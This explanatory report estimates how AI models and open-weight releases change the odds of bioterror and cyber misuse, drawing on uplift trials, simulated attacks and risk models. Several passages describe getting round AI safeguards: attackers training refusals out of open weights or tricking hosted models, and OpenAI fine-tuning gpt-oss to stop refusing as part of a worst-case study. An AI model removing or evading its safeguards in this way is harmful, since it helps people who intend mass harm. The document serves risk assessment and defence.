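Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy. Still, the virologists overestimated beginners' success with models by a factor of about eight, which is a reason for caution when specialists estimate the probability of each step in a misuse chain.

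### Low power and newer models

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. With the low success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

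The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but they don't rule out a modest one.

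It also sets no upper limit on what newer models can do. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a policy research institute, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one part of the DNA task, choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer.

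Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but many people had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 took a plan that could have worked into the laboratory, and 12 of them succeeded. As a chain, this is

60/77 × 29/60 × 12/29 = 12/77 ≈ 16%

The multiplication is exact because each fraction counts only people who had reached that stage. Of those who started the hands-on part with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. That part therefore held people back less than the 16% figure suggested, which had made it look nearly impossible for a novice.

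The bad plans often came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

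*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices computer-based biology questions and coding problems, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from the two studies that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If so, how much a better model raises the probability of the fourth link in a misuse chain, that the attacker gets help they could not otherwise get, would depend on whether the obstacle is planning or manual skill.

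After seeing the results, the forecasters did not expect rapid change. They predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030.

Repeating the trial takes time. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that companies launched four new leading models while it was running. He proposes a new trial about every six months. That could work for a closed model, because its developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem, but he says the plan fails for releases that nobody can roll back. The developer of an open-weight model would need the trial's result before release, or would have to rely on quicker tests that may not predict that result.

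### Constant failure rates in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents provide far more data on long chains than human volunteers do, because researchers can run them thousands of times.

Researchers at METR measured how agents' success depends on the length of a task, meaning the time a person needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for their results. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. If *h* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, then

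P(success on a task of length *t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life *h* of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. This is the multiplication rule for independent steps, and it gives the same answer whether we count an hour's work as one step or as six ten-minute steps.

High reliability then requires much shorter tasks. An agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated a half-life of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate at 15 minutes, which is a quarter as long. Ord thought a quarter was close enough to a third, given the noise. But METR's report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025),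 finds that the 80% lengths are generally a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% lengths. This suggests that success rates start to fall at shorter task lengths than Ord's formula predicts, and then fall more slowly.

Human success also declines more slowly. People in METR's data completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. Ord also notes that a mix of strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern.

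A mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. It will complete about 55% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict 9% success on four-hour tasks, but the agent will complete 25% of them, almost all easy ones.

Ord has since changed his mind, concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao argues that the data cannot establish this either, because if tasks differ in difficulty, the same curve could come from agents whose failure rate falls, stays constant or even rises during a task.

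Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate these explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. So an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, and treating retries as independent overestimates their benefit.

Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard in a longer task. In four experiments on two open models, he asked for a series of steps and then for twice as many. Each time, the longer task lowered the models' accuracy on the steps both versions shared. A success rate measured in a short test may therefore overstate how often the same step succeeds in a long chain.

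Even so, a constant loss per step is often a good summary. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs covering 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step. In the other eight, the decline was more abrupt. Strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then began to fail, which short tests would not reveal.

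### Simulated network attacks

The closest thing to a measured misuse chain is a pair of simulated attacks built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Last Ones is an attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours, and Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system. The Last Ones has 32 steps and Cooling Tower has seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

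An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. In AISI's later tests, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The last column below gives the chance of success at each step that would produce these results if every step were equally hard and independent.

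| Simulated attack | Model | Full completions | Implied chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 84.2% |

The average of 22 steps out of 32 does not mean the model had a 69% chance of success at each step. A run that stops at step 18 never attempts the later steps, but the average counts them all as failures. Treating 69% as the chance per step would put the chance of finishing at 0.69³², or less than one in 100,000. To get through 22 steps on average, an agent needs about a 97.6% chance of success at each step it reaches, which would let it finish 46% of the time. Three of the ten attempts finished, but ten are too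 few to distinguish a 30% rate from a 46% rate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

Scores on separate tasks are no better a guide. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solves 71.4% of AISI's hardest stand-alone hacking tasks. If every step of The Last Ones were that hard, and the model had only one try at each, it would finish about once in 50,000 attempts. Most steps must be easier than that, or the model must be able to recover from failures.

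The difficulty of the steps matters more than their number, since the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, twice as often as the seven-step one. Small improvements per step also greatly increase the chance of finishing a long chain. The newer version finished The Last Ones twice as often as the early version, though its implied chance of success per step was only about two percentage points higher. A test of single steps might not have detected that difference.

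These simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The attacker starts inside a small network with no defenders. The simulations measure an agent's ability to keep going, so they are better evidence about the fourth link of the chain than about the fifth, success despite defences.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones in general, which is close to AISI's July estimate for hacking skills. Once an open model caught up, an attacker could download it and practice on a private copy of a target's software as many times as their computing budget allowed.

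## What do published estimates of misuse chains say?

In the most detailed published estimate for biology, the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, and would rise to about 1% if AI systems became good at coaching novices. In the fullest set of estimates for cyberattacks, AI systems of late 2025 already raised expected damage in seven of nine scenarios. Most steps in these chains have a probability well below 90%. The totals are still large enough to matter because many people could try, or the same people try repeatedly.

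### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, then at the University of Oxford, published a simple risk-chain model of biological attacks. They asked whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few people with many. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to succeed at each one. They concluded that when the chain is long, an attack is more likely to come from a powerful attacker, even though weak ones are far more numerous, and that this reverses as the number of steps falls.

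Suppose there are 1,000 weak attackers for every strong one, and that a strong attacker completes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. If the attack takes ten steps, the strong attacker has a 35% chance of finishing, while the thousand weak ones can expect 0.006 successes in total. If it takes three steps, the strong attacker has a 73% chance and the weak ones can expect 27 successes. An AI system that does some of the steps would therefore increase the danger from weak attackers the most.

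Sandberg and Nelson's model describes how such a chain behaves, but using it requires figures, and these were slow to appear for AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, describes existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods.

### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to convert the results of tests on AI models into a yearly risk. He works at GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance. His scenario is narrow: one to five people, not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities:

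1. The number of people with the education and money to try.
2. The share who could make the virus in a working laboratory.
3. The share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside it, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
4. The share who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
6. The number of deaths if it does.

Righetti's chain puts ability before intent, the reverse of the misuse chain. The order doesn't change the product, as long as each figure is conditional on the ones before it. His chain also starts later. He assumes that a capable AI exists and that its safeguards don't work, so his results apply to any such model, whether or not its weights are public.

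He estimates the first four quantities separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

The evidence behind the figures varies a great deal. Righetti could count degrees in American education statistics and scale them up to the world, but to estimate intent he had to look for comparable behaviour. A database of past plots contained about two STEM graduates who might have used an epidemic virus if they had been able to, or roughly 0.01 per million people a year. Known plots to assassinate American presidents gave about 0.1 per million. He chose 0.03, and thinks the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

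Righetti then considers a hypothetical AI that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. It also helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. In an actual trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models.

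The table shows his central figures for today before the arrow and with such an AI after it. The fourth and last rows are products of the others.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
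| People who could do both | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The bottom row adds up to 0.16% today and 1.14% with the AI. Righetti's results, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he ran a simulation 100,000 times, drawing each quantity from a range, and reported the median.

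Every percentage in the table is far below 90%. A STEM graduate who sets out to start an epidemic has about a 0.05% chance of succeeding today, and would have about a 0.6% chance with the AI. A randomly chosen STEM graduate, whose intentions are unknown, has about a one in 64 billion chance of causing an epidemic this year. The chance that any of them does is 0.03% only because there are 20 million of them. A defender of open weights could therefore be right that any given plot would almost certainly fail, even if the yearly risk of an epidemic were 1%.

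The result also follows the pattern that Sandberg and Nelson described. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk today, though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. With the AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and STEM graduates account for 60%.

### A mislabelled link

In the body of the report, Righetti defines the third quantity as the share of people who succeed at the practical side of an attack, given that they could succeed in a laboratory. He puts it at 67% for biology PhDs and 26% for the other groups, because PhDs have a more convincing reason to buy what they need. His summary tables mislabel it as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make the best-trained people the most likely to fail.

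Righetti reports 89,000 capable people, which confirms that the percentages are success rates. Multiplying the central figures gives 124,000 if the percentages are success rates, or 98,000 with the lower figure for "everyone else" from his more detailed table. It gives 306,000 if the percentages are failure rates.

Both readings give nearly the same yearly risk, 0.16% and 0.18%, so someone who checked only the final answer would miss the problem. But on the mistaken reading, PhDs would account for only a third of today's risk, and a government might conclude that it should already worry mainly about novices.

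Righetti's figures for the same link are also inconsistent. He writes that he raised the figure for novices to 50%, but his detailed tables have 26% and his summary has 33%. Using 50% would barely change today's risk, which would be 0.20%. The risk with the AI would be 2.0%, nearly twice what he reports, because novices account for most of that risk.

### What drives the rise

A trial of the kind Righetti describes would measure only one number in the table, the share of STEM graduates who can make the virus. Raising that number alone from 1% to 11% takes the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti then assumes that the same AI would also help PhDs and people without a STEM degree, which brings the risk to 0.69%. He also assumes that novices would be twice as likely to try once they knew they might succeed, which brings it to 1.14%.

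Only about a third of the increase therefore depends directly on the trial's results, so even a very well-run trial would leave most of the increase to judgement. The other assumptions are reasonable, and leaving them out would probably make the estimate too low.

In a rough check on the laboratory figure, Righetti assumes 14 steps with a 3% chance of error at each, which gives a 65% chance of completing them all without error. He warns that treating the steps as independent makes this estimate too low.

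He also expects that, of the people who put in a month's work, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. The experts he surveyed thought that a STEM graduate had a 0.8% chance of making the virus with three months of effort, and a 7% chance with twelve. Most of the successes would therefore come from the few who keep going for at least a year. To raise the overall rate by much, an AI would have to help the larger number who give up within six months.

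Several reviewers of an early draft pointed out that anyone who can make a virus is unusually capable or determined, and so is also more likely to manage the practical side of an attack. Righetti raised the third quantity to reflect this. He keeps the same value for the case with the AI, although the AI is supposed to help with planning. He assumes that this help is cancelled out because the AI would also bring less capable people through the laboratory stage. If an AI helps with one step, an analyst can't simply keep the old figures for later steps, because different people will reach them.

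The fifth quantity, the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, comes from multiplying three other estimates. Righetti gives a 40% chance that any known design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He bases the three estimates largely on private conversations with experts and leaves out the details for security reasons, so outsiders can't check them.

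### Ranges and reviewers

Righetti's 90% range for today's risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, and his range with the AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. His central figure for today is at the bottom of the second range, and his central figure with the AI is well inside the first, so the uncertainty about either number is larger than the difference between them. But much of that uncertainty, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, applies to both figures and would move them up or down together, so the overlap doesn't mean that the AI might make no difference.

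Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year today (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with the AI (range 0.1% to 3.3%). They expected about 2,000 deaths a year today, as Righetti did, and 8,000 with the AI, compared with his 14,000. This agreement is less reassuring because the reviewers had read his draft before they answered, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Even so, some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

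These figures are all medians, but expected harm depends on the average. Half of the simulated results are below 0.15% and a few are above 1.4%, so the average is higher than 0.15%. Righetti uses lognormal distributions, which are lopsided, for many of his inputs. If the results are also lognormal, ranges as wide as his imply averages of roughly 0.35% today and 2.6% with the AI. Both averages are more than twice the medians, though the ratio between them is still about seven.

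### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

A researcher can also ask people to estimate the overall probability directly, without building a chain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that an AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

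These figures are close to Righetti's, but they are for a different event. The survey included states and organised groups as well as lone attackers, and set the death toll ten times higher. The survey's figures and Righetti's are also not independent evidence, because he used answers from the same survey to help choose several of his parameters.

Most of the experts expected an AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Since that condition has been met, their answers, taken literally, imply a 1.5% risk for 2028.

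But when the institute ran another survey a few months later, the median was still 0.3%. Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters and experts, but included accidents and counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. A quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. After they learned the result of Hong and colleagues' trial, their median estimate fell to 0.2%.

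The two groups were not the same, which may explain some of the gap between 1.5% and 0.3%. People may also react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one. Once an AI has passed a test and nothing terrible has happened, the test may seem less important. Either way, anyone who uses a conditional forecast from a survey in a chain should check whether people still believe it after the condition has come true.

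Parry and colleagues also asked which results from a future trial would change people's estimates of the risk. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only about double the estimated risk. We would expect this if novices' success in the laboratory is one step in a longer chain and the risk also has other sources.

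In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, and required the most capable models to have closed weights and protection against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Because the experts judged these measures together, we can't tell from the 0.4% how much closed weights would contribute.

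### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

Cybercrime is far more common than biological attack, so people who model it have more data. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a general method for estimating AI risks and a companion paper that applies it to hacking. In the method, Murray and colleagues estimate the expected damage in a year as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

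Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 11% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $44 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by a modest 20%, the damage roughly doubles to $91 million.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the things hackers do. An attacker has to succeed at every step, but some steps can be done in more than one way, and the model has three kinds of gate to represent this:

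- AND: the attacker needs every technique to work.
- OR: any one technique is enough, and the attacker can try them all.
- CHOICE: any one is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

If two independent techniques work 60% and 40% of the time, an AND gate gives 24% and an OR gate gives 76%. A CHOICE gate gives a figure in between, such as 50% if attackers pick each technique equally often. The right gate depends on the attack. A thief who can try every window in a house faces an OR gate, but if the first attempt sets off an alarm, the thief faces a CHOICE gate.

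The model accounts for AI using two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. For each factor, experts look at five tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate what the factor would be if criminals had an AI that could do that task. They give a best guess, a range and their reasons, then revise their estimates after discussing them with the other experts. The ransomware model described below has ten such factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates.

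### Multiplying a ransomware attack

One of the nine models describes a gang of about ten people with around $1 million, who rent ransomware from a larger criminal group and attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, copy the company's data, lock the originals and demand money. Without AI, Murray and colleagues give the main steps these chances:

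| Step | Chance, given the step before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 14% |
| Lock the data | 80% | 11% |

About 30% of victims then pay, so roughly 3% of attempts end in a ransom. Companies that refuse to pay still have to repair their systems, which the model counts as damage. The true product is a little lower than 11%, because the table omits steps that already had a chance of 85% or more, which the experts did not re-estimate. For example, three extra steps at 90% would reduce the product to 8%.

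Requiring every link to be likely would rule out this chain, even though ransomware is a familiar crime. Running malicious code has only a 50% chance of success, and the whole attack has an 11% chance. But a gang that makes 20 independent attempts a year can expect about two successes, and has a 90% chance of at least one. LockBit, one of the services that such gangs rented, featured in about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, and victims paid $91 million.

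### Seven scenarios out of nine

The nine scenarios run from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. In seven of them, Murray and colleagues estimate that the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. The largest increase was for the amateurs, because AI could already write convincing personal messages and gather information about the recipients. In some scenarios the increase comes mostly from additional attackers, and in others it comes mostly from attacks being more successful or more damaging.

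In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The estimators thought that clumsy AI tools might get in an expert's way, but the fall is also partly an artefact of their ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's. Cutting off the rare, very expensive attacks at the top of a range lowers its average, even if the typical attack stays the same.

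Nine human experts made the estimates for one model, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, from a malware analyst to a compliance officer, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. When humans and the AI estimated the same model, the humans expected a much larger increase in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight models are too low.

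Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and find where experts disagree. The figures are also out of date. In October 2025, the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%, and no model had finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack. A second set of estimates, for an AI that can do every task in both tests, is probably closer to the present, and its expected damage is higher still.

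Some of the simplifications make the estimates too low. Each model follows a single path through an attack, so it leaves out what the gang would do if that path were blocked. The nine scenarios don't cover all cybercrime, and the method can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Righetti doubled the number of willing novices by hand to account for people who would be attracted by better odds of success. The cyber models don't link the number of attackers to their odds of success, and doubling that number would double the estimated damage.

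The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders carry on as before, which makes the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but a company that used AI to find and fix its own flaws would lower the first figure in the ransomware chain.

The damage figure can also go out of date quickly. The average payment to LockBit's affiliates was about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the group. A 2025 estimate that used the 2024 payment would have been about six times too high, even if every other step was accurate.

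### When people can count the attacks

By late 2026, officials could tell whether AI-assisted attacks were becoming more common without relying on chained estimates. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

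According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate was more than seven times that of the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, though some may have happened weeks before the victims reported them.

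A count of recorded attacks replaces the chained estimate for the period it covers. If the estimate is 220 successful attacks and the police record 500, the 500 is the better figure, however carefully someone estimated the steps. The count reflects routes that the estimate left out, repeated attempts and the connections between steps. It misses only the attacks that nobody noticed or reported. But it can't show which step the estimate got wrong, and it doesn't directly measure the effect of the next AI model.

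The British agency reported that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This suggests that AI has mainly increased the number of attempts, and has done less to help attackers get past strong defences. In SaferAI's models, by contrast, attempts per attacker were never the biggest source of change, because the simulated experts predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of equipment would hold gangs back.

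The share of the rise due to open weights is much harder to estimate. Suppose a country records 1,000 more breaches a month than before. If AI played a part in 60% of the extra breaches, and half of those attackers used a downloaded model while the rest used a closed one, then open weights were involved in 300. So even when the total is known, estimating the part due to open weights still means multiplying estimates. Each percentage would need its own evidence, which the reports from Britain, Japan and the United States don't contain. Victims can often tell that someone broke in, but not which model the intruder used.

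No lone attacker is known to have started an epidemic, so there are no past cases to count. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. Thirty years without such an epidemic are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 9.5%, by the usual 95% standard. The chance of going thirty years without one would be 74% at Righetti's figure of 1% a year and 96% at his figure of 0.15%, so the historical record is only weak evidence for choosing between them.

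The earlier links in the biological chain may be easier to check. If people without the necessary skill are as likely to try as people with it, Righetti's figures imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them failures. A public database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, or about one every two and a half years. But many plots never become public, and some experts told Righetti that the true number of people in the United States who intend to use the poison ricin is more than 30 times the official figure. Security agencies may already know whether two or three attempts a year is realistic. If attempts became more frequent, they would have evidence of it, possibly years before anyone succeeded.

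## How much of the chain does releasing the weights change?

Releasing a model's weights, instead of offering it as a hosted service, mainly changes the middle steps of the misuse chain: whether someone can remove the safeguards, who can use the model, and how much it can help them. How far this raises the risk depends on how much those steps limited misuse under hosting and on what attackers could already get elsewhere.

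### The difference between two products

The added risk of a release is the chain's probability with the release minus its probability without it. Each probability is a product of links, so

added risk = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₆) − (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₆)

where each *r* is the probability of a link with the release and each *b* is its probability without it. The second product is rarely zero, because an attacker who can't download the new model may use an older one, trick a hosted one, or do without.

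Suppose eight of 100 gangs succeed with an older model. After a release, all 100 switch to the new model and ten succeed. All ten successful attacks used the new model, but the release added only two.

Doubling any one link doubles the total, and smaller increases compound. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial with novices was a 1.4-fold increase. If a release raised three links by that factor, the total would be multiplied by 1.4³, or about 2.7. Someone who studied only one of the three would see a modest effect and miss most of the increase.

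If each link is already probable, releasing the weights can't raise the total probability much. Six links at 90% each give a total of 53%, which a release could raise by a factor of at most 1.9, since no link can go above 100%. Six links at 50% each give 1.6%, which could in principle rise by a factor of 64.

These ratios can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Raising one link by ten percentage points, whether from 10% to 20% or from 90% to 100%, raises the probability of the whole chain by ten points multiplied by the product of the other links. That is 5.9 points if the other five links are each at 90%, but only 0.3 points if they are each at 50%. A release therefore adds most when it greatly strengthens one weak link in an otherwise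 strong chain, as it might for a gang that has money, a motive and a poorly defended target but lacks skill.

### Hosted models and public weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: wider access, easier customisation, use on the user's own machines, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and its inability to monitor use. The table shows how these properties affect each link in the chain when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already hosts.

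| Link | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weights contain a hazardous capability | The developer controls any further training | Anyone can add abilities with further training |
| Someone removes the safeguards | The attacker has to get past filters that the developer can repair | Users can leave filters off and train refusals away |
| A person who intends harm uses the model | The developer can check customers and ban accounts | Nobody can ban a user who has a copy |
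| The model gives help unavailable elsewhere | The developer may notice a pattern of misuse and stop it | The attacker can make unlimited attempts in private |
| The attack succeeds despite defences | The developer may be able to warn the target | The developer sees nothing, but defenders can run the model too |
| The harm is large | The developer can withdraw the model after a first attack | Copies keep working, so attackers can repeat the attack |

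Publishing the weights adds more risk at the second link when the developer had protected the hosted version well. If determined attackers get past the hosted safeguards 80% of the time, publishing the weights can multiply that link's probability by at most 1.25. If they get past them 5% of the time, the multiplier can be as high as 20. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards fail too.

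Price can affect the third and fourth links. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker with a fixed budget can make many more attempts with a cheap model.

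A release can also weaken the fifth link. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help.

A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, and this matters more as time passes. Suppose a gap in a hosted model's safeguards creates a 1% chance of a serious attack each month. If the developer closes the gap after a month, the total chance of an attack is 1%. If the weights are public and the monthly chance stays the same, the total after two years is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Better defences would probably lower the monthly chance, but a comparison that covers only the first few weeks would miss nearly all of this risk.

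### The added-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues also proposed the method that most later work on open weights follows. They use the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
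3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps supply the baseline, which people who warn about a release often leave out. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from fraudulent emails to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say those six studies don't, on their own, show that open models increase the risk, though this doesn't make the studies wrong.

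Two worked examples reach opposite conclusions. The added risk from software that searches automatically for security flaws was judged low in February 2024, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. The added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent was judged considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but a customised open model let someone with no skill produce images of a particular person, and there were already victims.

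The first of these judgements depended on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By November 2026 British officials were seeing attackers use cheap open models, so that analysis would need redoing today, though the stated assumption at least makes it clear which part.

The framework is a checklist and doesn't turn the answers into a probability. Kapoor and colleagues also say it can't settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

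### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI made an unusually thorough comparison of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that an attacker can change that version, so they tried to produce the most dangerous version they could and tested it.

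They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and preserved its abilities. Then they trained it to do as well as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking contests. They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

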